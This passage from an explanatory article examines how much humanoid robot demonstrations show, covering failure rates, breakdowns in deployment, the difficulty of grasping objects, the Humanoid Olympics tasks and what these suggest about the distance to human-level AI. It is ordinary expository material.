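HoST's 20 successes in 20 trials on the real G1 are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%. A robot that failed that often would still get through 20 trials without failing about one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower. However, HoST had only five trials on each of the four terrains, and five successes in five trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

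The table also covers only the conditions tested. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that a robot might pour a glass of wine in a demonstration without being able to pour from every bottle into every glass. Even hundreds of successes with one bottle would be very weak evidence that the robot could pour from another. Levine wants large-scale, quantitative evaluations in real environments.

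Useful jobs have many steps, and errors add up. If a job has ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

To finish the job 95% of the time, the robot would have to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. If failures tend to occur together, for example because a badly lit room disrupts every step, the robot will finish the job more often than this formula predicts, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts.

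Letting the robot try again can help a lot. If it gets one retry per step, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, each step works 99.75% of the time and the whole job works 97.5% of the time. But a robot that fails because it has misjudged the shape of a handle will probably misjudge it again. If half of the failures recurred on every attempt and a retry fixed all the others, the job would succeed only about 78% of the time.

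The failure also has to be harmless. A robot can start again if it sits back down halfway through getting up, but not if it drops a glass. One failure can also cause another. When Washburn inspected the burst hose on Atlas, he found a dent that might have come from an earlier fall.

### What deployment adds

The failure rate in these calculations is constant, but real machines wear out. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot for warehouses, found that after some time in the field, a few of its robots began falling over when they crouched. Once upright, they worked normally. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing over time, until crouching disconnected a cable. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in.

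The fault appeared only after thousands of steps. A new robot could have crouched 299 times in a row without falling, enough for the last row of the table, and its engineers would still not have known about the fault. Velagapudi's account is the company's own, but the company has no obvious reason to invent a failure of its product.

Short videos also don't show whether a robot overheats. TWIST, a system developed by researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University, lets a person control a humanoid's whole body by moving their own. The researchers reported that their robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially in tasks that involved crouching. This is consistent with the large torque needed to support a robot on bent knees. A six-second rise is far too short for that much heat to build up.

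Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that a year or two ago the G1 could carry a light box for at most five minutes and then had to cool for 30 to 60. At that rate it could work between 8% and 14% of the time. He said that improved versions manage 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 of rest, or between 33% and 60%. These figures come from a podcast, not from controlled measurements. Understanding AI also says it is unclear how far the problem extends beyond Unitree, which uses cheaper components to keep its prices low.

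New surroundings can also make a robot fail. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. The engineers responded by buying a lot of carpets. Demonstrations rarely show this kind of work because they take place on floors the developers already know.

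Robots must also be safe for the people nearby. A legged robot usually falls if its motors stop, so Agility keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots goes on the machine. Most of the rest pays for safety systems, as Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. Humanoids might avoid some of that cost because they weigh less than many industrial robots. In 2024 Brooks wrote that he had rarely seen a technology reach deployed robots within ten years of a laboratory demonstration. That figure is a rough guide, based on his long experience rather than a count of projects.

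### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations are still good evidence of progress when the same test is repeated under similar rules. The winning time in the robot 100 metres fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025, according to New Scientist's *On your marks, get set, fall!* (2025), to 8.64 seconds a year later. More than twice as many teams competed in the second Games, and a bigger field tends to have a faster winner, but that could hardly explain a 60% drop.

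A company's successive demonstrations can also show its progress. In 2022 people had to carry an early Optimus prototype on stage, and two years later the robots walked among the guests. Unitree's robots changed formation at a slow walk in the 2025 gala and at a run in 2026. A teleoperated demonstration can still show what the hardware can do. If a person can pour a drink through a robot's hands, the hands are good enough for pouring drinks and the missing part is the software. Knowing this helps an engineer decide what to work on next.

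Some developers also disclose what an ordinary promotional video would leave out. Boston Dynamics described its crashes, and Physical Intelligence reported that its robots succeeded only 52% of the time on a set of household tasks. After criticism of its October event, Tesla released a video with labels for autonomy and playback speed, but didn't say how many takes the video had needed. At a trade show in March 2026, several roboticists singled out a demonstration by the company Generalist, whose robot put a phone into its box and took it out again. They were impressed mainly because the company said it had prepared in a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall.

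### What to ask about a robot video

A viewer can't check the code or the motors, but can look for answers to these questions:

- **Who or what was controlling each part of the robot?** Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises scepticism unless the developers explicitly claim full autonomy. Even then, it is worth asking whether the robot chose its actions or followed a script.
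- **Is the whole task visible in one shot, at normal speed?** Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist quoted in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, noticed that most shots in one Optimus video lasted two or three seconds. He said that scientific papers always require uncut footage. At four times normal speed, a one-minute clip represents four minutes of work.
- **How many attempts were there, and what counted as a success?** "Nine out of ten" is more informative than one perfect take, provided that the developers fixed the number of attempts beforehand and didn't change the software along the way.
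- **What had the developers arranged or rehearsed?** Launchers, a familiar floor and a scripted fall can all make a robot look more adaptable than it is.
- **How much new work did this task take, and how much would the next one take?** Three months of preparation for one show has a different meaning if the next show needs only three days.
- **What happened when something changed?** The best evidence is a trial with an object, room or starting posture that the robot had not met in training.
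- **How long can the robot keep going, and what does a failure cost?** A robot that handles one item a minute with 99% reliability will fail about five times in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable if it drops cardboard boxes, but not if it is lifting a patient.

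## Why handling objects is harder than standing or dancing

A robot broke the human 100-metre record at the Beijing Games, but humanoids there struggled with practical jobs such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, says 25 of the events were unlike anything in the human Olympics. They included bricklaying, sorting books and picking up beans with tweezers.

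A robot's ability to sprint is a poor guide to its general physical ability, including whether it can use a hammer. The comparison is rough, since teams can enter different robots for the two tasks. But a robot can also handle objects well without being able to walk. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot that turned a key in a lock while fixed in place.

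Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation is the core unsolved problem in robotics and that solving it would unlock more than 90% of the value. His company works on that problem, so he has an interest in saying this, but packing boxes, cooking and nursing do all consist largely of handling things.

### A floor and a plastic cup

A running robot pushes on the road at every stride, but the road hardly responds. As Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything". After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks told Scientific American that such robots aren't interacting with the real world, which is wrong if taken literally.

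A cup does a great deal. A robot holding one between two fingers relies on friction. If each finger presses with force F, friction at that finger can support at most μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well two surfaces grip each other. To keep the cup from slipping, the robot needs

F ≥ mass × g / 2μ

A thin plastic cup holding 300 grams of water weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the cup is dry and the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5, a robot gripping it between two fingers has to press with at least 2.9 newtons per finger. If the cup buckles at 6 newtons, the robot can use any force between 2.9 and 6. If the cup gets wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger has to press with 7.4 newtons to stop it slipping, which would buckle it. No gripping force will work, so the robot has to support the cup another way, such as by putting a finger underneath.

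The floor sets no such upper limit. A standing G1 presses on it with 343 newtons, and pressing 20 newtons too hard breaks nothing.

Many robots have trouble keeping force within a narrow range because their controllers command positions, and the force depends on how far the arm is from its commanded position. If an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, and its target is a centimetre beneath the surface of a cup, it will press on the cup with 20 newtons. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson guessed from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres. For this arm, errors of that size correspond to forces of 20 to 60 newtons.

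Making the arm ten times softer would reduce the unwanted force to between 2 and 6 newtons. But the cup's weight would then pull the arm down by 1.5 centimetres, unless the controller was given that weight in advance.

With force control, the robot instead measures how hard it is pressing and adjusts its target until the force is right, wherever the surface turns out to be. Many tasks require controlling position and force at the same time. To open a door, for example, a robot's hand has to follow the handle's arc, and Holson notes that a robot that pulls hard in any other direction tends to lose its grip.

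### Touch, and why simulators struggle

People use touch to control force. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) cites research that found about 17,000 pressure sensors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, so a person can hold a cup lightly and tighten their grip only when it moves. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, register how hard the hand is pulling.

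He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to remove a match from a box and light it. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, but she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles as she tries to turn it round, and takes four times as long.

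Robot hands have little of the human hand's dexterity or sense of touch. Most are still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, or a set of suction cups. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said that touch sensors are more expensive, more delicate and much less advanced than cameras.

A robot could in principle practise handling objects in a simulator, as the G1 practised standing up, but contact with objects is harder to simulate than contact with a floor. The force between two hard surfaces can rise from zero to a large value within a fraction of a millimetre, and a simulator that updates 1,000 times a second can miss the moment when they meet. Simulators therefore approximate, for example by letting two objects overlap slightly before pushing them apart, and they often reduce friction to one or two numbers. The resulting errors may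 not matter much for a foot on a floor, but they can determine whether a key goes into a lock.

Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a wooden block's position and orientation. To simulate a T-shirt, engineers might track points a centimetre apart on the front and back. If each side measures 70 by 50 centimetres, that makes 7,000 points with 21,000 coordinates, and any part of the shirt can press against any other. The simulator must also model how the fabric stretches and slides over itself. Domain randomisation can cover a wide range of floors, but it is much harder to cover all the ways a shirt might move and deform.

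### Pulling a shirt from a full bag

A person can pull a shirt out of a packed bag in a few seconds, often finding it without looking. Brooks similarly describes reaching into the inner pocket of his bag and recognising the things inside by feel. Inside the bag, a camera on a robot's wrist would mostly capture cloth pressed against the lens.

The robot then has to grasp only the shirt. If it pinches too little fabric, the shirt will slip out of its fingers, and if it pinches too much, it may pull out a pair of trousers as well.

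Next it has to pull. The shirt weighs about 2 newtons, but suppose the other clothes press on it from both sides with 20 newtons each, and the coefficient of friction is 0.4. The pull needed is

2 × 0.4 × 20 + 2 = 18 newtons

or nine times the weight of the shirt. Friction also drags the bag upwards with 16 newtons. If the bag and the rest of its contents weigh less than about 1.6 kilograms, the whole bag will rise with the shirt, so the robot needs its other hand to hold the bag down.

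If the shirt stops moving, it may just be tightly packed, and pulling harder will help. But a sleeve may have caught on the zip, in which case pulling harder may tear it. A person usually notices the difference in how the resistance builds up, and pulls in another direction. When the shirt comes free, the resistance drops from 18 newtons to 2 almost at once, and a robot arm that doesn't react will jerk backwards.

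A robot doesn't have to do the job as a person would. It could tip the bag out and pick up the shirt in full view of its cameras. Warehouses have made similar changes. According to Brooks, soft packaging and suction cups have developed together so that robots can pick up parcels more easily. But companies promote humanoids as machines that can take over human jobs without changes to how the work is done, and a robot that tips out every bag does not meet that standard.

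### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson was disappointed by the kickboxing robots at the 2025 Games in Beijing because he thought people wanted robots to do their chores. In September 2025 he published 15 tasks he called the Humanoid Olympics, most of which an eight-year-old could do. He chose tasks that seemed to need abilities that robots of the time lacked, such as force sensing at the wrist, a sense of touch, and fingers that can do more than open and close.

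An entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. Physical Intelligence, which trains AI models to control robots, responded within about three and a half months. The ticks in this table mark the tasks it completed within the spirit of the rules:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
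| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door ✓ |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt ✓ | Turn a sock inside out ✓ | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window ✓ | Make a peanut butter sandwich ✓ | Use a key ✓ |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-poop bag ✓ | Peel an orange |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a worktop ✓ | Clean peanut butter off its own hand ✓ | Wash a greasy pan ✓ |

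That makes ten tasks. Scientific American counted 11 because the robot also peeled an orange, but it used a metal tool, which the rules did not allow. The robot couldn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Other teams did the tasks with the round doorknob and the matched socks.

Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The robot learned to turn a sock inside out from about eight hours of recordings. Understanding AI reports that these recordings came from 176 successful examples, and that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

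A robot with a 52% success rate needs 1.9 attempts on average for each success. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and do no damage, the robot takes 8 to 19 times as long as a person to finish a job.

The sock recordings also suggest where some of the slowness comes from. The 176 examples total eight hours, or about 2.7 minutes each. A person was operating the robot, so unless the recordings contain a lot of idle time, the operator was also slow at this task when working through the robot's grippers. A policy that imitates such recordings is likely to be slow as well. Robots are getting faster at some tasks. Generalist said in April that its GEN-1 model could assemble a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

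Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and had thought that spreading peanut butter and inserting a key would require force sensing. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he found that its robots had no force sensors. A camera close to the fingers shows how much the rubber on the gripper deforms, or how far a knife sinks into the bread, and the policy apparently estimates from the images how hard the robot is pressing. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

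Most of the engineering behind these results came before anyone recorded data for the sock task. Physical Intelligence started from π0.6, a model that had already learned from many other robot tasks, and trained it further on each new one. The eight hours cover only the addition of one skill to that model. When the company gave the same further training to a model that had learned only from images and text, it completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average.

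### The harder list

In January 2026 Holson published 15 more tasks, including catching an egg thrown from a metre away, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a cover on a duvet, carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. He also dropped the rule against speeding up the video.

More than seven months later, around the start of September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. This is weak evidence of difficulty, because companies may have had higher priorities than winning an informal medal. But there is good reason to expect slower progress. Holson points out in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that none of the original tasks required fast movement. A robot that takes ten times as long as a person can still wash a pan, but it would be too slow to catch an egg.

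Other tasks are hard because they have many steps. Taking out the rubbish means pulling the bag from the bin, carrying it through a door, down some stairs and through a gate, and then wheeling the outdoor bin to the kerb. A robot has to remember which steps it has finished. Physical Intelligence announced a memory system in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes, but many tasks people do take hours.

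### Why Brooks thinks humanoids won't become dexterous

Brooks, who had worked with Holson at Robust.AI, published his essay on dexterity in the same month as Holson's first challenge. He argued that today's humanoids would not learn to handle objects as people do, even though investors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training them. He thought it would take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be deployed at a profit.

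Brooks begins with the claim that human dexterity depends on touch, and his most vivid evidence is the match experiment. The woman in the experiment had learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingertips, so her difficulty without it doesn't rule out that someone who had never had that feeling could learn another way. A reader of the essay raised the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what factory work or nursing requires.

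Physical Intelligence's results are a more serious problem for him, because its robots used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors. These results show that cameras can replace touch when they can see the contact, but not that a robot could find a shirt in a full bag, where the camera can't see the contact.

Brooks argues that machine learning has succeeded where engineers already knew how to capture the right data. Speech recognition used sound-processing methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what listeners need. Image recognition used networks modelled partly on the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. Touch has no such tradition, and nobody can record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else.

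The gap in the technology is real, but three successes can't establish that learning always needs this kind of preparation. Language models are an awkward example for Brooks because many researchers expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well. He admits that their success surprised him. He could answer that text contains everything a machine has to produce to write, whereas a video of a hand leaves out the forces a robot has to apply.

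He objects to learning from video because a video can show a thumb on a jar lid without showing how hard the thumb is pressing. When he wrote the essay, Tesla and the humanoid company Figure had said they would train their robots on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Physical Intelligence's success doesn't refute his objection, because its examples came from people operating robots. Unlike videos of people, those recordings include the commands that produced each movement.

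Figure has since moved closer to Brooks's position. Its Helix 02 system, announced in early 2026, uses touch sensing and cameras in the palms, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The essay is therefore partly out of date as a description of the industry, but the change supports its argument that touch is useful.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. A typical policy only reacts to its sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan, such as finding the shirt, gripping it and then pulling, and use touch to adjust each step. This is the least developed part of his case, and he bases it partly on personal experience.

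When readers asked whether a slow robot might still be useful, Brooks replied that he meant current approaches won't be able to learn the tasks at all, even slowly. So he can't dismiss a robot for taking a minute to use a key, but he can fairly ask whether it could do the same with a different key.

### New backgrounds, new objects and new tasks

A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack might next have to pack the same backpack in a different room, pack a different backpack, or open a jar. People would call success at any of these tasks generalising, but the tasks make very different demands on the robot.

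A new background changes what the cameras see but not the movements the robot needs to make. In the past, a change in lighting could make a robot fail. Pete Florence, the chief executive of Generalist, told Understanding AI that this problem is basically "solved", at least for his company. Holson was less confident about Physical Intelligence's robots. He told Scientific American that they might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock, and that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

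New objects can be harder to handle because they may need new movements. Florence gave the example of a robot that has trained on a backpack with a zip and then gets one with buckles. Understanding AI's reporter saw a milder case at a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, where a robot from the company Galbot was taking boxes off shelves. Galbot had to train it on each new product, but said this took only five minutes.

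Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) reports a test in which the company showed its S1 model a demonstration of a familiar task and then changed the scene. The model coped when testers moved objects by up to 30 centimetres or swapped them for different ones with the same use. Its performance fell significantly only when the new layout forced it to do half the actions with the other arm. This suggests that how much the movement has to change matters more than whether the object is new.

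A robot given a new task also has to work out what it is supposed to achieve. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild AI both claimed that their models could learn a new task from a single demonstration, which would be a large advance on 176 socks.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and with no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. This rose to 83% after brief training on five minutes of examples. The demonstrations were mostly recordings of movements and sensor readings that people made with a pair of handheld grippers, so they contained much more information than an ordinary video. Generalist calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest.

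Skild AI showed its model, S1, one ordinary video of a person doing a task, then had a robot attempt it. The tasks lasted up to ten minutes. When staff filmed someone potting a plant, a robot running S1 was doing the job 11 minutes after recording began. On tasks outside its training data, S1 succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 9% for a version given written instructions instead of a video.

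The 66% is the success rate for single steps, not the share of plants that S1 pots successfully. People intervened after failures so that the testers could grade every step. At that rate, a robot working without help would finish a task of ten independent steps about 1.6% of the time. S1's actual completion rate could be much higher, because it often tries again after a mistake and some tasks are easier than others.

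Both sets of figures come from the companies' own tests. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that Generalist's announcement included no independent validation. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* (2026) notes that Skild AI has not released its benchmark or said how many trials it ran.

If the results hold up, they count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim about video, because S1 apparently learned what to do from a video alone. But Skild AI trains its models on a mixture of human video, simulation, and recordings from handheld grippers and teleoperated robots, so S1 may have learned only the order of the steps from the video, and how hard to press from the teleoperated robots.

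People who watched the plant-potting session also saw only the last few minutes of a great deal of engineering. The largest models in Skild AI's comparison had trained on 100,000 hours of data, which is 50 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The company says it spends three dollars on checking data quality for every dollar it spends on collecting data.

Holson's second list would be a good outside test of both models, because neither company chose the tasks and the rules are public. If a robot saw one demonstration of a person hammering in a nail, then did it in an unfamiliar workshop with an unfamiliar hammer, it would have generalised in all of these ways at once.

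## What robot engineering says about the distance to human-level AI

Watching a robot stand up is not enough to tell whether human-level AI is near or far away. Some people conclude that human-level AI must be near because a robot can already do this. Others learn how much work the rise took and conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Viewers can make either mistake even if they know that standing up is hard for a robot, have checked that nobody was operating it from a distance, and don't assume it could hammer in a nail, and so have avoided all the mistakes described so far.

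### "The robot can stand, so human-level AI is near"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He used it for the belief that AI research moves along a single line towards human-level intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, brings the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

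An early success shows how far away a goal is only if the same method can cover the remaining distance. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but getting the rest of the way requires a rocket, and climbing taller trees doesn't help to develop one.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) blames overconfidence about AI on four fallacies. The first is to treat progress on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. Her examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson system and the language model GPT-3, which people had described as steps towards something much bigger. The second is to assume that the same things are easy or hard for machines as for people. Researchers at Google DeepMind had called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades,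 which people find easy, was much harder for AI.

Someone who watches a robot do a backflip can easily commit both fallacies at once. They assume that the backflip is the hard part of what human bodies do, and that robots need only a little more of the same progress to do easy things like picking up a cup.

Five years later, Mitchell's example of Deep Blue looks stronger than the example of GPT-3. Deep Blue's engineers built it to search through chess positions, and it could not have learned to hold a conversation. GPT-3 learned from text on all kinds of subjects, and its maker, OpenAI, developed the same approach into models that now solve research-level mathematics. So the people who called GPT-3 a step toward human-level AI were at least partly right. Mitchell also listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but chatbots became fluent within about two years.

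The best reply to Dreyfus is therefore that some methods are general. If one method keeps succeeding at tasks its designers didn't have in mind, each success is some evidence about the remaining tasks. Mitchell notes that by 2021 deep learning had already driven the main advances in speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding.

Probability theory can show how much a given success should change someone's mind:

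odds after = odds before × P(success | near) / P(success | far)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. They put the probability of seeing a robot stand up at 0.9 if human-level AI is near and 0.8 if it is far away. Seeing a robot stand up then multiplies the odds by 1.125, which raises the 20% to 22%. A factor close to 1 is reasonable, because a human-size robot could already get up in 2003.

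Now suppose the viewer sees one robot learn hundreds of unrelated tasks with little new work. The viewer would expect this with probability 0.5 if human-level AI were near, but only 0.05 if it were far. The odds that it is near therefore grow tenfold, and the viewer's probability rises from 20% to 71%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the range of what a method has learned matters more than how impressive any one result looks.

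By this standard, the policies that make the G1 stand up are more like Deep Blue than GPT-3. HoST needs a separate policy for each terrain, and most of Spraggett's policies did badly on a robot they hadn't been trained on. Reinforcement learning itself is much more general, since researchers have also used it to master Go and improve language models. A viewer who sees only the robot can't tell how general the method behind it is.

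### "Standing up took so much work, so human-level AI is far away"

The pessimistic conclusion that human-level AI is far away depends on treating engineering effort as a measure of the distance. By this reasoning, if it takes 27 scoring terms and 4,096 simulated robots to reproduce something a toddler can do, reproducing everything an adult can do must take an enormous amount of work.

The effort a task takes depends on the tools available, as the change from hand-written routines to reinforcement learning showed. Anyone who had predicted the future of computer vision from its decades of slow progress before 2012 would have been far too pessimistic.

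Engineers can also reuse their work, so the cost of the first skill is a poor guide to the cost of the rest. Suppose that the first skill takes one person-year and that doing all human physical work requires 10,000 skills. If every skill costs as much as the first, the total is 10,000 person-years. But suppose that each time the number of skills doubles, the cost of the next one falls by 20%, as costs often do in manufacturing. The nth skill then costs

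n<sup>log₂ 0.8</sup> ≈ n<sup>−0.32</sup> person-years

and the 10,000th takes about 19 days. The total is about 760 person-years, less than a tenth as much. Both scenarios start with the same year of work on the first skill, so that year can't show which one we are in. The cost could also rise, if engineers have begun with the easiest skills.

A large amount of work doesn't necessarily take a long time. A thousand engineers could do 10,000 person-years of work in a decade if they could divide it up.

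Finally, the gloomy conclusion assumes that the rest of AI has to wait for robots. Recent results in mathematics show that it doesn't.

### What happened in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems published by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each author spent several weeks on a short piece of research and turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check.

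When Epoch AI released the original 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Some of the scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*:

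| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The scores at the top and bottom of the table are for different sets of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed 7, leaving 43. A wrong answer key can make a model look worse than it is, so the corrections may account for some of the rise, but they can't account for most of it. At launch, all the models together had solved only three problems. Even if they had also given correct answers to all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, they would have solved 15 out of 43, or 35%.

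Another concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original set. If that access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, although the difference was not statistically significant. This result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro but doesn't test Astra.

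Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated because AI models had solved every problem at least once. Astra solved the last one, which was written by the mathematician Jay Pantone. He said that AI models used to look for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Over roughly the same fourteen months, robots got much better at recovering from falls and learned to wash a greasy pan, but they still failed at such chores about half the time. Their clumsiness did not slow AI's progress in mathematics.

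Treating 97.6% as most of mathematics would be another first-step fallacy. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI models 68 unsolved problems, with a budget of $300 for each. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Astra solved two of them.

Leading in mathematics doesn't guarantee leading in other desk work either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest score on Epoch AI's mathematics index, at 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's software engineering index, 164 to 167.

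### What counts as human level

People define human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), in different ways. Whether robots matter in judging how far away it is depends on which tasks the definition includes.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, used a demanding definition in its June 2026 report. In every mainly non-physical occupation, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The definition excludes plumbing and counts only the non-physical parts of an architect's job, so a system could meet it even if no robot could do physical work.

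According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Because these dates assume that it arrives this century, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

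Other definitions include physical work. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a forecasting analysis on a personal website, defines "full" high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. It forecasts this for 2043 to 2050 or later, and a form of AGI defined by economic effects for 2038 to 2048. Under the broader definition, a robot's inability to get up off the floor would be a serious obstacle, but getting up is only one of a great many tasks it would have to do.

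*Futures of Intelligence* goes too far in attributing almost all the variation in public forecasts to people mixing up such definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its experts a single definition, and their middle 50% range still covered 26 years.

Definitions also affect whether people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model. One of Astra's most striking results was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments by acting in them. But the test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

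Astra also got two different scores on that test, depending on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Hidden engineering therefore matters for AI without a body too, since nobody could tell from the 99.9% score alone how much of it depended on the surrounding software.

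### Whether intelligence needs a body

People who leave physical work out of their definition of human-level AI assume that a machine without a body could do all other work. If it couldn't, slow progress in robotics would also delay the automation of office work.

In 1976, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that intelligence does not need a body. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that a system for manipulating symbols, such as a digital computer, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". On this view, a body only supplies the input and carries out the output.

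Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites neuroscience research that found rich connections between the brain areas that control thinking and those that control sensing and moving. Work in psychology and linguistics also suggests that people build abstract concepts on physical ones, as when they speak of grasping an idea. If common sense depends on a physical foundation of this kind, a machine without a body may keep making mistakes that no toddler would make.

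This is good evidence about people, but it doesn't show that every intelligence has to develop as theirs did. Astra's mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the claim that abstract reasoning requires a body. Someone who holds that view could answer that language models pick up bodily experience second-hand, from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but if a machine can get the benefits of a body this way, it doesn't need one of its own to do office work.

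A more modest claim is that intelligence requires a way to act and see what happens. In 2021 Mitchell could fairly describe neural networks as passively taking in data. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to act and learn from the results, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It did so by turning each environment into a compact set of logical rules. These results suggest that a model can learn by acting without a physical body.

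However, the puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A shirt in a packed bag behaves much less predictably. Even if reasoning doesn't need a body, learning how cloth, food and tools behave might take a lot of physical practice, and that would matter for any definition of human-level AI that includes housework or nursing.

### Self-driving cars as a test

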